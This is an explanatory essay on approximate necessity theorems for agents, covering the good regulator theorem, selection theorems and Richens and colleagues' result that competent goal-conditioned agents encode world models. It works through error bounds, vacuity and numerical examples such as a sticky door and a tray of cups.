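# What approximate necessity theorems could establish about frontier AI models

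## What a necessity theorem claims, and when the claim is empty

A necessity theorem is a mathematical proof that every agent that performs well enough on some set of tasks must have a certain internal structure, or at least carry certain information. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as a thermostat, an animal, a robot, or a language model operating a computer. The structure is usually a model of the environment from which one could predict the results of the agent's possible actions.

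Such theorems interest people who work on AI safety because large neural networks are much easier to test than to interpret. If good scores on the right tests implied a particular internal structure, researchers could infer that structure from the scores alone. For example, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if the agent sometimes fails. Whether a result like this applies to frontier models, the most capable current systems, depends on what the proof assumes and how much error it allows.

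### Sufficient and necessary

An outfielder who could estimate a baseball's speed and angle, allow for gravity and drag, and solve the equations would know where the ball was coming down and could run there to catch it. A model of the ball's flight is therefore sufficient for catching it.

A player does not need to predict where a ball will land in order to catch it. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) describes a simpler rule. Once the ball is high in the air, the player watches it while running and adjusts speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The player and the ball then arrive at the same place together. Gigerenzer adds that even experienced players are bad at estimating where a ball will land, which suggests that they are not computing the landing point.

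Now suppose the fielder must catch balls and also, on request, point to the landing spot before taking a step. The fielder can't use the gaze rule to find that spot in advance. Anyone who reliably does both tasks has some way of predicting the landing point from the ball's early flight, whatever form this takes in the brain. Necessity theorems likewise start from a set of tasks broad enough that every shortcut fails on at least one of them.

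A necessity claim requires an argument that nothing else would have worked, and watching people succeed does not provide one. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, had eleven people chase virtual balls while the strength of gravity varied by 10 per cent in either direction. Under normal gravity, a predictive strategy and a gaze-type rule give almost identical running paths. Under altered gravity the paths differ, and the participants' paths fitted the predictive strategy better. This counts against the view that fielders only follow their gaze, but it does not show that prediction is necessary, because the gaze rule would also have got them to the ball.

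Control theory had the same gap for decades. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that the classical results show how an optimal controller can base its actions on beliefs about the hidden state of its environment, but not whether it must.

### The terms

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The *transition function*, usually written $P_{ss'}(a)$, gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next action. A *goal-conditioned agent* has a policy that also takes a goal as input, so the same agent can be asked to pursue many different goals.

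Competence has to be expressed as a number. Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and the robot succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its *failure rate* is the relative shortfall, $\delta = 1 - 0.6/0.8 = 0.25$. Because the comparison is with the best achievable result, a robot that succeeds one time in ten has a failure rate of zero if no policy could do better.

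*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds that people use "world model" for predictors of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. The necessity theorems need a narrower definition. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the transition function with a stated error bound: $|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$. A network that registers where every piece stands on a chessboard represents the current state, but that representation is not a world model on its own, because a world model in this sense also covers what each move leads to.

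### Behaviour, information, mechanism

The phrase "must have a world model" can stand for conclusions of very different strength.

The weakest claim is only that the agent behaves *as if* it had a model. Gigerenzer quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins describing a ball-catcher as someone who behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Representation theorems in economics are results of this type. They show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. Such an assignment reveals nothing about what the agent has learned.

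A stronger conclusion is that the policy contains enough information to determine facts about the environment. Someone with the complete policy could calculate those facts without access to the environment. For example, a courier might memorize the quickest route between every two addresses in a town. An outsider could work out from those routes which streets are one-way, even if the courier has never looked at a map or thought about the street plan.

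The strongest conclusion about mechanism is that some part of the system holds the model, that the system consults it when choosing, and that tampering with that part would change the choices accordingly. Richens and colleagues say they have not proved this. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model but leaves open whether the agent uses one to plan. It is a separate, open question whether systems that behave like agents must also be built like agents, usually with some kind of search procedure inside. Much of the discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent-Structure Problem* index page lists posts on the question going back to 2019. "Contains a world model" can fairly describe both a system that encodes the information and one that uses it to choose, so it is easy to prove the first and then write as if the second had been proved.

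### The good regulator theorem

These results originated in cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to move model-making "from optional to compulsory" for both engineers and brains.

In their setup, a system produces events $S$, a regulator responds with events $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of $Z$ is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

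The proof starts with a regulator that, in some system state, sometimes picks an action leading to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one leading to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the outcome distribution more lopsided, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only among actions that lead to the same outcome. Removing this useless randomness leaves exactly one action for each system state. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and they call it a model because its actions are the images of the system's events under a mapping.

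This is a very thin sense of "model". Suppose a room has a crude heater, and the weather outside is mild or freezing with equal probability. With the heater off, the room settles at 12 degrees in mild weather and at 0 in a freeze. With the heater on full, a safety cut-out holds the room at an uncomfortable 45 degrees in either. Leaving the heater off gives an outcome with one bit of entropy, and leaving it on gives zero, so the optimal regulator always runs the heater on full. Its action is a function of the weather, as the theorem requires, but the function is constant, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

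Richens and colleagues emphasize the point about constant policies, and do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof does not support its title, since it covers only good regulators that are free of unnecessary complexity, a limit Conant and Ashby concede in their comments on the theorem. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem, that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can consistently interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and the interpretation is partly the observer's choice, so the result is closer to the as-if family than to a finding about the agent's internals.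 Control engineers developed a stricter related result, the internal model principle, under which perfect and robust regulation requires a controller to reproduce the dynamics of the external signals acting on it.

### Selection theorems

The idea returned in the alignment literature as a research programme. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed looking for results on what kind of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. The "kind of agent" covers questions such as whether the agent has goals or a world model, what form these take, how they connect with each other, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. The hope is that enough such theorems would show what sort of thing training tends to produce, including things that nobody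 aimed for.

A selection theorem can state a property of all optimal agents without mentioning selection, leaving the reader to add that training pushes towards the optimum. Wentworth lists the good regulator theorem and the coherence theorems as existing examples of this form. The coherence theorems are closely related to the representation theorems above. Wentworth has published a repaired version of the good regulator theorem, and acknowledges that the existing theorems "have various holes".

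The programme requires only that a structure be favoured, meaning common among the selected agents. A necessity theorem establishes something stronger, that the structure is present in every agent that meets the performance condition, whether the agent was trained, bred or written by hand. The terms are used loosely, and Nayebi's "selection theorems" are necessity theorems in this sense.

### Why "optimal" is not enough

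Conant and Ashby's proof shows that denying its conclusion would contradict the assumption that the regulator is exactly optimal. If the regulator is even slightly worse than optimal, there is no contradiction, and the conclusion no longer follows. "Real agents are rarely optimal", as Richens and colleagues put it, and trained networks are a clear example. A network of finite size, trained on finite data, will fall slightly short of optimal somewhere, and a language model that samples its words at random will also fall short by chance.

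A nearly optimal agent need not have even an approximate version of the structure that an optimal agent must have. Suppose a robot has to leave a building each evening by one of two doors. The left door is open on 999 evenings in every 1,000, the right door is open on the remaining one, and a notice in the lobby shows which is open. An optimal robot has to read the notice. A robot that always goes left has a failure rate of only 0.001, even though it has no information about which door is open.

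A theorem about real systems therefore has to allow for an agent that sometimes fails, and use its failure rate to bound the error in its world model. Richens and colleagues prove such a theorem for deterministic agents that see the whole state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their result to randomised agents and partly hidden environments.

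A theorem about memory shows how a guarantee of this kind weakens as an agent's performance falls. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that may be in either of two environments without knowing which. For example, two buildings might have an identical corridor, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the corridor with different memories in each. Let $\eta$ be the agent's shortfall in expected score, divided by the loss from a wrong turn in the corridor, where that loss is adjusted for how likely the agent is to get there and how late. If $\eta$ is the same in both buildings, the two distributions of memory states must be at least $1 - 2\eta$ apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The guaranteed distance is 0.9 at $\eta = 0.05$ and 0.4 at $\eta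 = 0.3$. At $\eta = 0.5$ it is zero, and the guarantee is empty because any two distributions satisfy it.

The tolerance can be very small. Suppose a wrong turn loses the agent one point, the agent is certain to reach the corridor, and each step of delay discounts the score by 1 per cent. If the agent reaches the corridor at step 100, the guarantee holds as long as the agent's shortfall stays below about 0.18 points. If it reaches the corridor at step 500, the limit is about 0.003 points.

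### Vacuous bounds

A bound is *vacuous* when it is no better than what one could say without examining the agent. For a transition probability, an error bound of 0.5 or more is vacuous, because a guess of one half is never wrong by more than 0.5. A vacuous bound can still be true, and it is not evidence that the structure is missing. An agent with $\eta$ above one half may still keep the two buildings perfectly distinct in memory, but the theorem gives no reason to think it does.

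Whether an approximate theorem is informative about a real system depends on the size of the bound, the breadth of the tasks, and the system's error level.

Asymptotic statements can hide the numerical size of the bound. The error in the recovered model may shrink as the agent becomes more competent, even though the bound on that error is above one half at every level of competence anyone has reached.

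The breadth of an agent's goals matters even when the agent is perfect. Richens and colleagues prove that if all we know about an agent is that it is optimal at every goal concerning the immediate result of its next action, the best obtainable bound on the transition probabilities is 1. Such an agent can pick the best action every time without its choices revealing how probable anything is. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

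In the DeepMind group's own experiment, the worst-case failure rate was too high for their main theorem to guarantee anything. They trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every amount of training they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, which made its worst-case failure rate 1. Their extraction procedure still recovered the transition function with a low average error, so the agent had a model that the theorem as stated could not establish.

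Longer and more varied tasks make a theorem more informative about any agent that passes, but they also make passing harder. For example, an agent that completes each sub-goal with probability 0.99, independently of the others, completes fifty in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Its failure rate is therefore about 0.4, where an ideal agent's would be zero.

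## Reading an environment model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove their main theorem by building an algorithm that calculates the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices. The algorithm gives the agent a long series of goals and records the first action it takes for each one. It needs no access to the agent's internals and no observations of the environment. If it works on every sufficiently competent agent, then every such agent's policy must contain the information needed to calculate those probabilities.

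### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. It is *stationary*, meaning the transition probabilities never change, and *communicating*, meaning every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. The agent sees the full state at every step, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and the same goal always produce the same action.

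The simplest goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, or to take a chosen action there, now, at the next step, or eventually (with no deadline). Richens and colleagues write these goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

Simple goals combine into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into either-or goals, where completing any one of several sequences is enough. One of the paper's examples is a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This is an either-or goal made of two sequences, each with three sub-goals, so its depth is 3.

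An agent is competent to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

This definition is silent about training, architecture, beliefs and rationality. Theorem 1 states that for any such agent with $n > 1$, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the error of the estimate is at most

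$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper and grows as the failure rate approaches 1.

### Betting on a sticky door

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that swings shut by itself. Pushing the door opens it with probability $p = 0.3$. We don't know $p$ and want to find it by watching the robot's choices.

We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start by flashing a light, and then the door must open at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or it can start by sounding a horn, and then the door must open more than $r$ times. (In the proof, the two first actions are the action under study and any other action.) The first action is effectively a bet on how often the door will open, because afterwards the robot can only walk to the door, push it, and see what happens, ten times.

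A competent robot can always return to the door for another push, because the environment is communicating and "eventually" has no deadline. Every push succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, because the environment is stationary and only the current state matters. The number of openings, $X$, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

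The proof also has to show that no other plan has a higher chance of success. Richens and colleagues do this by imagining an extra action that teleports the agent straight back to the door. Adding an action can't lower the best achievable success rate, and with teleportation the best rate is the binomial one. An agent that can't teleport reaches the same rate by walking, so that rate is its maximum too.

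An optimal robot bets on the more likely outcome. We raise $r$ from 0 to 10 and track the bet. The last column gives the robot's failure rate on that goal if it makes the wrong bet but does everything else perfectly.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Optimal bet | Failure rate if the bet is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than 0 | 0.971 |
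| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than 1 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than 2 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most 3 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most 4 | 0.823 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | at most 5 | 0.950 |
| 6 | 0.989 | 0.011 | at most 6 | 0.989 |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.002 | at most 7 | 0.998 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | at most 8 | above 0.999 |
| 9 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | at most 9 | above 0.999 |
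| 10 | 1 | 0 | at most 10 | 1 |

The bet switches at $r = 3$, the smallest $r$ for which "at most $r$" is the better side. This is the median of the distribution, and dividing it by the 10 pushes gives the estimate $3/10 = 0.3$.

This estimate is exactly right partly by luck. An optimal robot would switch at 3 for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.355, so ten pushes locate the probability only to within about a tenth. More pushes would locate it more precisely. For small failure rates, Richens and colleagues subtract one half from the switch point before dividing, which would give 0.25 here. The two estimates converge as the number of pushes grows.

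Each push adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it, and one for the outcome. Counting the opening action, a goal with $m$ pushes has depth $n = 2m + 1$, so ten pushes give a depth of 21. The goal is also very wide, because the formal version lists each of the 1,024 possible records of ten pushes as a separate sequence.

To recover the whole transition function, we repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent therefore needs to be competent only at these diagnostic goals, although the theorem as stated assumes competence at every goal up to depth $n$. By Nayebi's count, there are on the order of $n|A||S|^2$ diagnostic goals, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. We can ask fewer questions than that by finding each switch point through repeated halving. With 100 pushes, this takes about seven questions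 instead of a hundred.

### Rare and certain outcomes

If pushing never opens the door, a bet on "more than 0" can't succeed, so any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to bet on "at most 0", and the estimate is exactly 0. The same reasoning gives exactly 1 for a door that always opens. In a deterministic environment, the procedure therefore recovers every transition without error from any agent whose failure rate is below 1.

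The probabilities of unlikely outcomes are harder to recover from an agent's choices. With ten pushes, an optimal robot bets on "at most 0" whenever the door opens less than about 6.7 per cent of the time, so its choices are the same whether the door opens once in twenty pushes or never. Richens and colleagues accept this as a real feature of limited agents, because at any finite depth there can be rare transitions that a competent agent need not have learned. The absolute error for such transitions is small, but the relative error can be very large.

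### How imperfection blurs the switch

An imperfect robot may bet on the less likely side, but only where the two sides are close enough. It can choose "at most $r$" only if

$$P(X \le r) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(X > r),$$

and the same condition holds with the sides exchanged. If neither side is ruled out, the choice at that $r$ tells us nothing.

In the door example, the robot still has to switch at exactly 3 when the allowed failure rate is $\delta = 0.2$. The lowest failure rate for a wrong bet in the table is 0.38, at $r = 2$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may bet either way at $r = 2$ and $r = 3$, so its first "at most" bet can come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. With $\delta = 0.9$, the range is 0.1 to 0.5.

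At the same failure rate, more pushes give a more accurate estimate. With 100 pushes and $\delta = 0.5$, the switch must come between 28 and 32, so the estimate is between 0.28 and 0.32. There are ten times as many pushes as before, but the range of possible switch points has only doubled, from two counts to four. This range grows with the width of the binomial distribution, which is proportional to the square root of the number of trials $n$. Dividing by $n$ gives an error proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ when $\delta$ is small. Even a perfect agent has an additional error proportional to $1/n$, because the switch can only happen at a whole number.

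For larger failure rates the proof needs a cruder argument. At the switch point $r^*$, the chance of at most $r^*$ openings and the chance of at least $r^*$ openings must both be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean, and here it gives

$$|r^* - mp| \le \sqrt{\frac{mp(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $m$ and replacing $m$ with $(n-1)/2$ gives the bound in Theorem 1. This bound is somewhat loose. For ten pushes and $\delta = 0.5$, it allows an error of 0.205, about twice the largest error that can occur in the example.

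The failure rate covers the whole task, but the estimate depends only on the opening bet. A robot that always bets correctly and then breaks down on half of its attempts has a failure rate of 0.5, yet its switch point is exactly right. The proof can't use this, because the bound must also hold for a robot with the same failure rate that never breaks down but bets badly.

The argument also assumes a deterministic agent, since a robot that chose its first action by tossing a coin would have no switch point. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the argument to stochastic agents by finding the point where the more probable action changes, which works for failure rates below one half.

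Richens and colleagues conclude from the formula that any failure rate below 1 is good enough if the goals are sufficiently deep. This is mathematically correct, but an agent may be unable to keep its failure rate fixed as the goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent acts only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, its worst-case failure rate $\delta$ goes to 1 as the goal depth $n$ goes to infinity.

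The same paper also gives a version in which the agent chooses between *exactly* $r$ successes and *exactly* $r+1$. The switch then marks the most likely count instead of the median, and the algebra is simpler. For an optimal agent, a switch at $r$ means that the probability lies between $r/(m+1)$ and $(r+1)/(m+1)$. For the sticky door the range is 3/11 to 4/11, with a midpoint of about 0.32. But the agent usually fails in this version, whereas the better bet in the original always has at least an even chance of success. Exactly 3 openings in 10 tries have only a 27 per cent chance, and exactly 30 in 100 only about 9 per cent.

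### Why immediate goals are not enough

At depth 1 the bound in Theorem 1 divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Theorem 2, the result on immediate goals described earlier, shows that no other method can extract a model from even optimal *myopic* agents, which pursue only such goals.

Suppose we ask the robot to have the door open at the next step, and it pushes rather than pulls. It would do so if pushing worked 30 per cent of the time and pulling 10 per cent, and also if the figures were 90 and 80, because the choice depends only on which action is more likely to work.

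The formal proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. So any choices by an optimal myopic agent are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for any given transition.

An agent's choice to push shows that pushing is at least as good as pulling, but comparing actions only ranks them. The diagnostic goals of Theorem 1 let us recover a probability by comparing the door's behaviour with a known number, such as 3 in 10. A goal of depth 3, which offers a bet on whether the door will open on a single push, is enough to reveal whether $p$ is above or below one half.

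### The experiment

Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

These agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then calculated the best policy under those estimates. The extraction algorithm was given only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can recover a model that is known to be there, but not whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

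The algorithm was also a simplified version that uses unbroken runs and has weaker guarantees. For the sticky door, it would offer a bet on either ten failures in a row, which has probability 0.028, or $k$ openings in a row. One opening has probability 0.3, two have 0.09 and three have 0.027, so an optimal agent switches from openings to failures at $k = 3$. Again taking the midpoint between the whole numbers on either side of the switch, we solve $(1-p)^{10} = p^{2.5}$ and get an estimate of about 0.28.

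The mean errors in the recovered probabilities include these:

| Goal depth used for extraction | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error only up to a depth of about 100. Beyond that, the algorithm recovers the agent's estimates about as precisely as it can, and most of the remaining error is in the estimates themselves. Training matters more than depth. At depth 600, twenty times as much experience reduces the error by a factor of five, close to the 4.5 expected from counting outcomes in a sample twenty times larger.

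The paper reports that the mean error falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in Theorem 1. Here $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent keeps its average failure rate at or below 0.04, so the trend runs from worse-trained agents to better-trained ones. The theorem relates worst-case error to worst-case failure, and the averages in the experiment followed a similar pattern.

Whether 0.031 is a small error depends on which transitions were averaged. The paper describes the average as covering all combinations of state, action and next state. At least three quarters of those combinations are impossible in this environment, and guessing zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05. If the average covers only the possible transitions, the same guess would give an error of at least 0.2, and 0.031 is a good result. The second reading fits the numbers better, because an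 agent that takes 10,000 steps tries each action in each state about 100 times, and the ordinary sampling error for an outcome with probability 0.2 is about 0.03.

The run-based goals also help to explain how agents with fairly good models could have a worst-case failure rate of 1. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.3 and the agent's estimate is 0.31. The agent must bet on either 300 failed attempts in a row or 95 openings in a row. By its estimate the openings are slightly more likely, so it bets on them. The 300 failed attempts are actually about 1,600 times more likely, so the agent's failure rate on this goal is above 0.999, although its estimate is off by only 0.01. Even the better bet succeeds only about three times in $10^{47}$ attempts, so nobody could measure this failure rate by running the agent. It has to be calculated from the true transition probabilities.

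## How large the error bound is and what it must beat

The experiment measured how wrong the recovered probabilities were in one small environment. Theorem 1 limits the error in every environment that meets its assumptions, and we can find out how tight that limit is by putting numbers into the formula:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 on every goal up to depth 50. For a transition that happens half the time, the error bound is 0.106, so the estimated probability must lie between about 0.39 and 0.61. Halving the bound requires roughly four times the depth, and reducing it to 0.01 requires a depth of about 5,560.

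The bound rises slowly with the failure rate $\delta$ until $\delta$ is high. At depth 50 the bound is 0.101 for a perfect agent, 0.143 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.319 at $\delta = 0.9$. It becomes vacuous when it reaches 0.5, at a failure rate of about 0.96.

A depth of 50 allows only 24 tries at the transition, because each try uses two sub-goals. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals, but Lu and colleagues and Nayebi use $n$ for the number of tries and also call it the goal depth. Their depth of 50 is 101 in the theorem's terms, where the bound is 0.075 instead of 0.106.

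The difference affects a published comparison. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, Lu and colleagues report that their bound exceeds the measured error by 0.0035 and Theorem 1's bound exceeds it by 0.0531, which they describe as a nearly fifteenfold improvement. But they use $n = 100$ in both formulas, which means 100 tries in theirs and only about 50 in Theorem 1. With 100 tries in both, the improvement is about tenfold.

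### The formula is looser than the argument behind it

An agent with failure rate $\delta$ has to switch from betting on "more than $r$" successes to betting on "at most $r$" as the binomial cumulative probability rises from $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$ to $1/(2-\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this range is narrow, from 0.474 to 0.526.

With 24 tries and $p = 0.5$, the chance of at most 11 successes is 0.419 and the chance of at most 12 is 0.581. The agent must therefore switch at exactly 12, as a perfect agent would. It could switch elsewhere only if its failure rate were above 0.277.

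If we see a switch at 12, $p$ lies between 0.473 and 0.527. Guessing the middle of that range gives an error of at most 0.027, about a quarter of the formula's bound. Most of this error comes from rounding to a whole number of successes, and the agent's imperfection adds only 0.007.

The extra slack comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which also holds for distributions much less regular than the binomial. Even for a perfect agent, it allows the switch to be one standard deviation away from the average number of successes, although the two are never more than about one success apart. The standard deviation grows with the number of tries, so the formula gets looser as goals get deeper. The table gives figures for $\delta = 0.1$ and probabilities near one half.

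| Tries | Goal depth | Theorem 1's bound | Largest actual error | Part due to rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.167 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| 24 | 49 | 0.108 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |

The last two columns follow the $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$ pattern that Richens and colleagues derive for small failure rates, where the $1/n$ term comes from rounding. But the constants in the paper's version are so large that at 24 tries its explicit form gives 0.13, which is worse than the simple formula. Part of this looks like a slip in the last line of the derivation, which has $\sqrt{2\pi}$ where the preceding steps give $\sqrt{2\pi}/2$. With the smaller constant the result is about 0.08, and most of what remains is a generous allowance for approximating the binomial distribution with a normal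 one.

The looseness of the bound matters most for weak agents. With 24 tries and a failure rate of 0.99, the formula gives an error bound of 1.02, which is uninformative because an estimate of a probability can't be off by more than 1. But for $p = 0.5$, even this agent has to switch between 6 and 18, so the estimate is off by at most 0.25.

For short goals, the bound that Lu and colleagues prove for bets between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ successes is tighter. At $\delta = 0.1$, $p = 0.5$ and 24 tries, it is 0.056. But at that failure rate it never falls below 0.031, however deep the goals are, and beyond about 240 tries Theorem 1's bound is smaller. This is because neighbouring counts become almost equally likely as the number of tries grows. An agent that tolerates a 10 per cent shortfall can then confuse a range of counts that grows in proportion to the number of tries, and dividing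 by that number leaves a constant error.

### Outcomes too rare to show up

For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 50 and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.021. This is small in absolute terms but about twice the probability, so the recovered model could assign the outcome zero probability and still be within the bound.

A tighter formula would not change this. With 24 tries, a perfect agent makes the same choices for every probability below about 2.8 per cent, and a one-in-a-hundred outcome begins to affect those choices only at 69 tries. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.1, we need 75 tries to be sure of seeing a difference, which requires a depth of 151. For a one-in-a-thousand outcome, we need 747 tries and a depth of 1,495.

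Simpler goals make the problem worse. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* recovers probabilities from goals that each offer only two sequences, such as a single success or a long run of failures. These goals are less demanding for the agent, and the error shrinks like $(\log n)/n$. But with 24 tries, an optimal agent prefers the run of failures whenever the probability of success is below about 9.4 per cent, and the method then estimates it as zero.

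The formula is also difficult to use in practice because it contains the true probability, so someone who has only the estimate must solve for the values of $p$ compatible with it. At depth 50 and $\delta = 0.1$, an estimate of zero means only that the probability is below 4.3 per cent. That range includes 1 per cent, and a robot with a 1 per cent chance of dropping its load on each trip has a 63 per cent chance of dropping it at least once in a hundred trips.

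### A model that predicts nothing

Most transitions in a large environment are rare or impossible, so a small average error can be easy to achieve. A model that assigns probability zero to every transition has a mean error of exactly $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, because the true probabilities of the next states add up to 1 for any given state and action. That is 0.05 with 20 states and 0.001 with 1,000 states. In an environment with 1,000 states, a mean error of 0.01 is therefore ten times as large as the error of a model that assigns zero to everything.

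Theorem 1 sometimes guarantees nothing better than a model that gives every outcome a probability of zero. Suppose a robot drops a ball into a tray of 100 cups, and the ball is equally likely to land in each. We question a perfect agent using goals with 24 tries. The ball has a 1 per cent chance of landing in any given cup, which is below the 2.8 per cent threshold, so the agent's choices give an estimate of zero for every cup. All 100 estimates are within the theorem's bound.

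With $k$ equally likely outcomes, the bound beats the zero prediction only if the depth exceeds $1 + 2(k-1)/(1-\delta)$. At $\delta = 0.1$, this threshold is about 43 for 20 outcomes and about 2,220 for 1,000.

Nayebi's bound for average performance must also beat the zero prediction. It limits the error averaged over all next states, and one of its terms is the average failure rate divided by a constant smaller than 1. It can therefore beat the zero prediction only if the average failure rate is below $1/|S|$. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds because most of the bets in the average are easy.

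In Richens and colleagues' experiment, the zero prediction has an average error of 0.05 if the average covers all 20 next states, and at least 0.2 if it covers only the possible ones. The size of the reported errors also favors the second reading. Two probability distributions over 20 states can differ by at most 2 in total, or 0.1 per state, but the reported error after 500 steps is 0.155 even at depth 600, where the algorithm recovers the agent's own estimates almost exactly. On the second reading, all the reported errors are smaller than the zero prediction's, the smallest by a factor of six.

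### From single probabilities to whole predictions

Someone using a world model usually wants to know the chance of an event, such as the ball landing anywhere in the left half of the tray. Small errors on many cups can add up to a large error on that event. The standard measure of this error is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute errors on the individual outcomes.

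Suppose the tray has 20 equally likely cups and we want a total variation distance of at most 0.1. The error on each cup must then be at most 0.01. At $\delta = 0.1$, Theorem 1 guarantees this only at a depth of about 1,060. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution lowers the required depth to a little over 120, or about 60 tries.

Planning needs even more accuracy. Lu and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted chance of success grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the distance is 0.1 at each step, the limit on the error is 0.5 after five steps and 1 after ten, where it no longer rules anything out. To predict a ten-step plan to within 0.1, we would want a distance of 0.01 per step. The depth required by Theorem 1's bound grows with the inverse square of the distance, so the 20-outcome case would require a depth of about 105,600.

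### Asking about coarser events

The requirement falls sharply if we ask about fewer, broader outcomes. Since a goal can name a *set* of states, a diagnostic goal can ask how often the ball lands in the left half of the tray instead of in cup 7. The proof works as before, with the probability of the whole group in place of the probability of a single state. These are the depths that Theorem 1's bound requires for a total variation distance of 0.1 at $\delta = 0.1$, when the outcomes are equally likely:

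| Outcomes distinguished | Goal depth required |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57 |
| 4 | 168 |
| 20 | 1,057 |
| 1,000 | 55,501 |

Grouping can also make rare outcomes visible. In the tray with 100 cups, suppose 30 are cracked. With 24 tries, the agent's bets don't reveal the chance of the ball landing in any single cup, but they easily reveal the 0.3 chance of it landing in a cracked one. Grouping doesn't help when the event we care about is itself rare, such as the ball landing in the one cup with no bottom.

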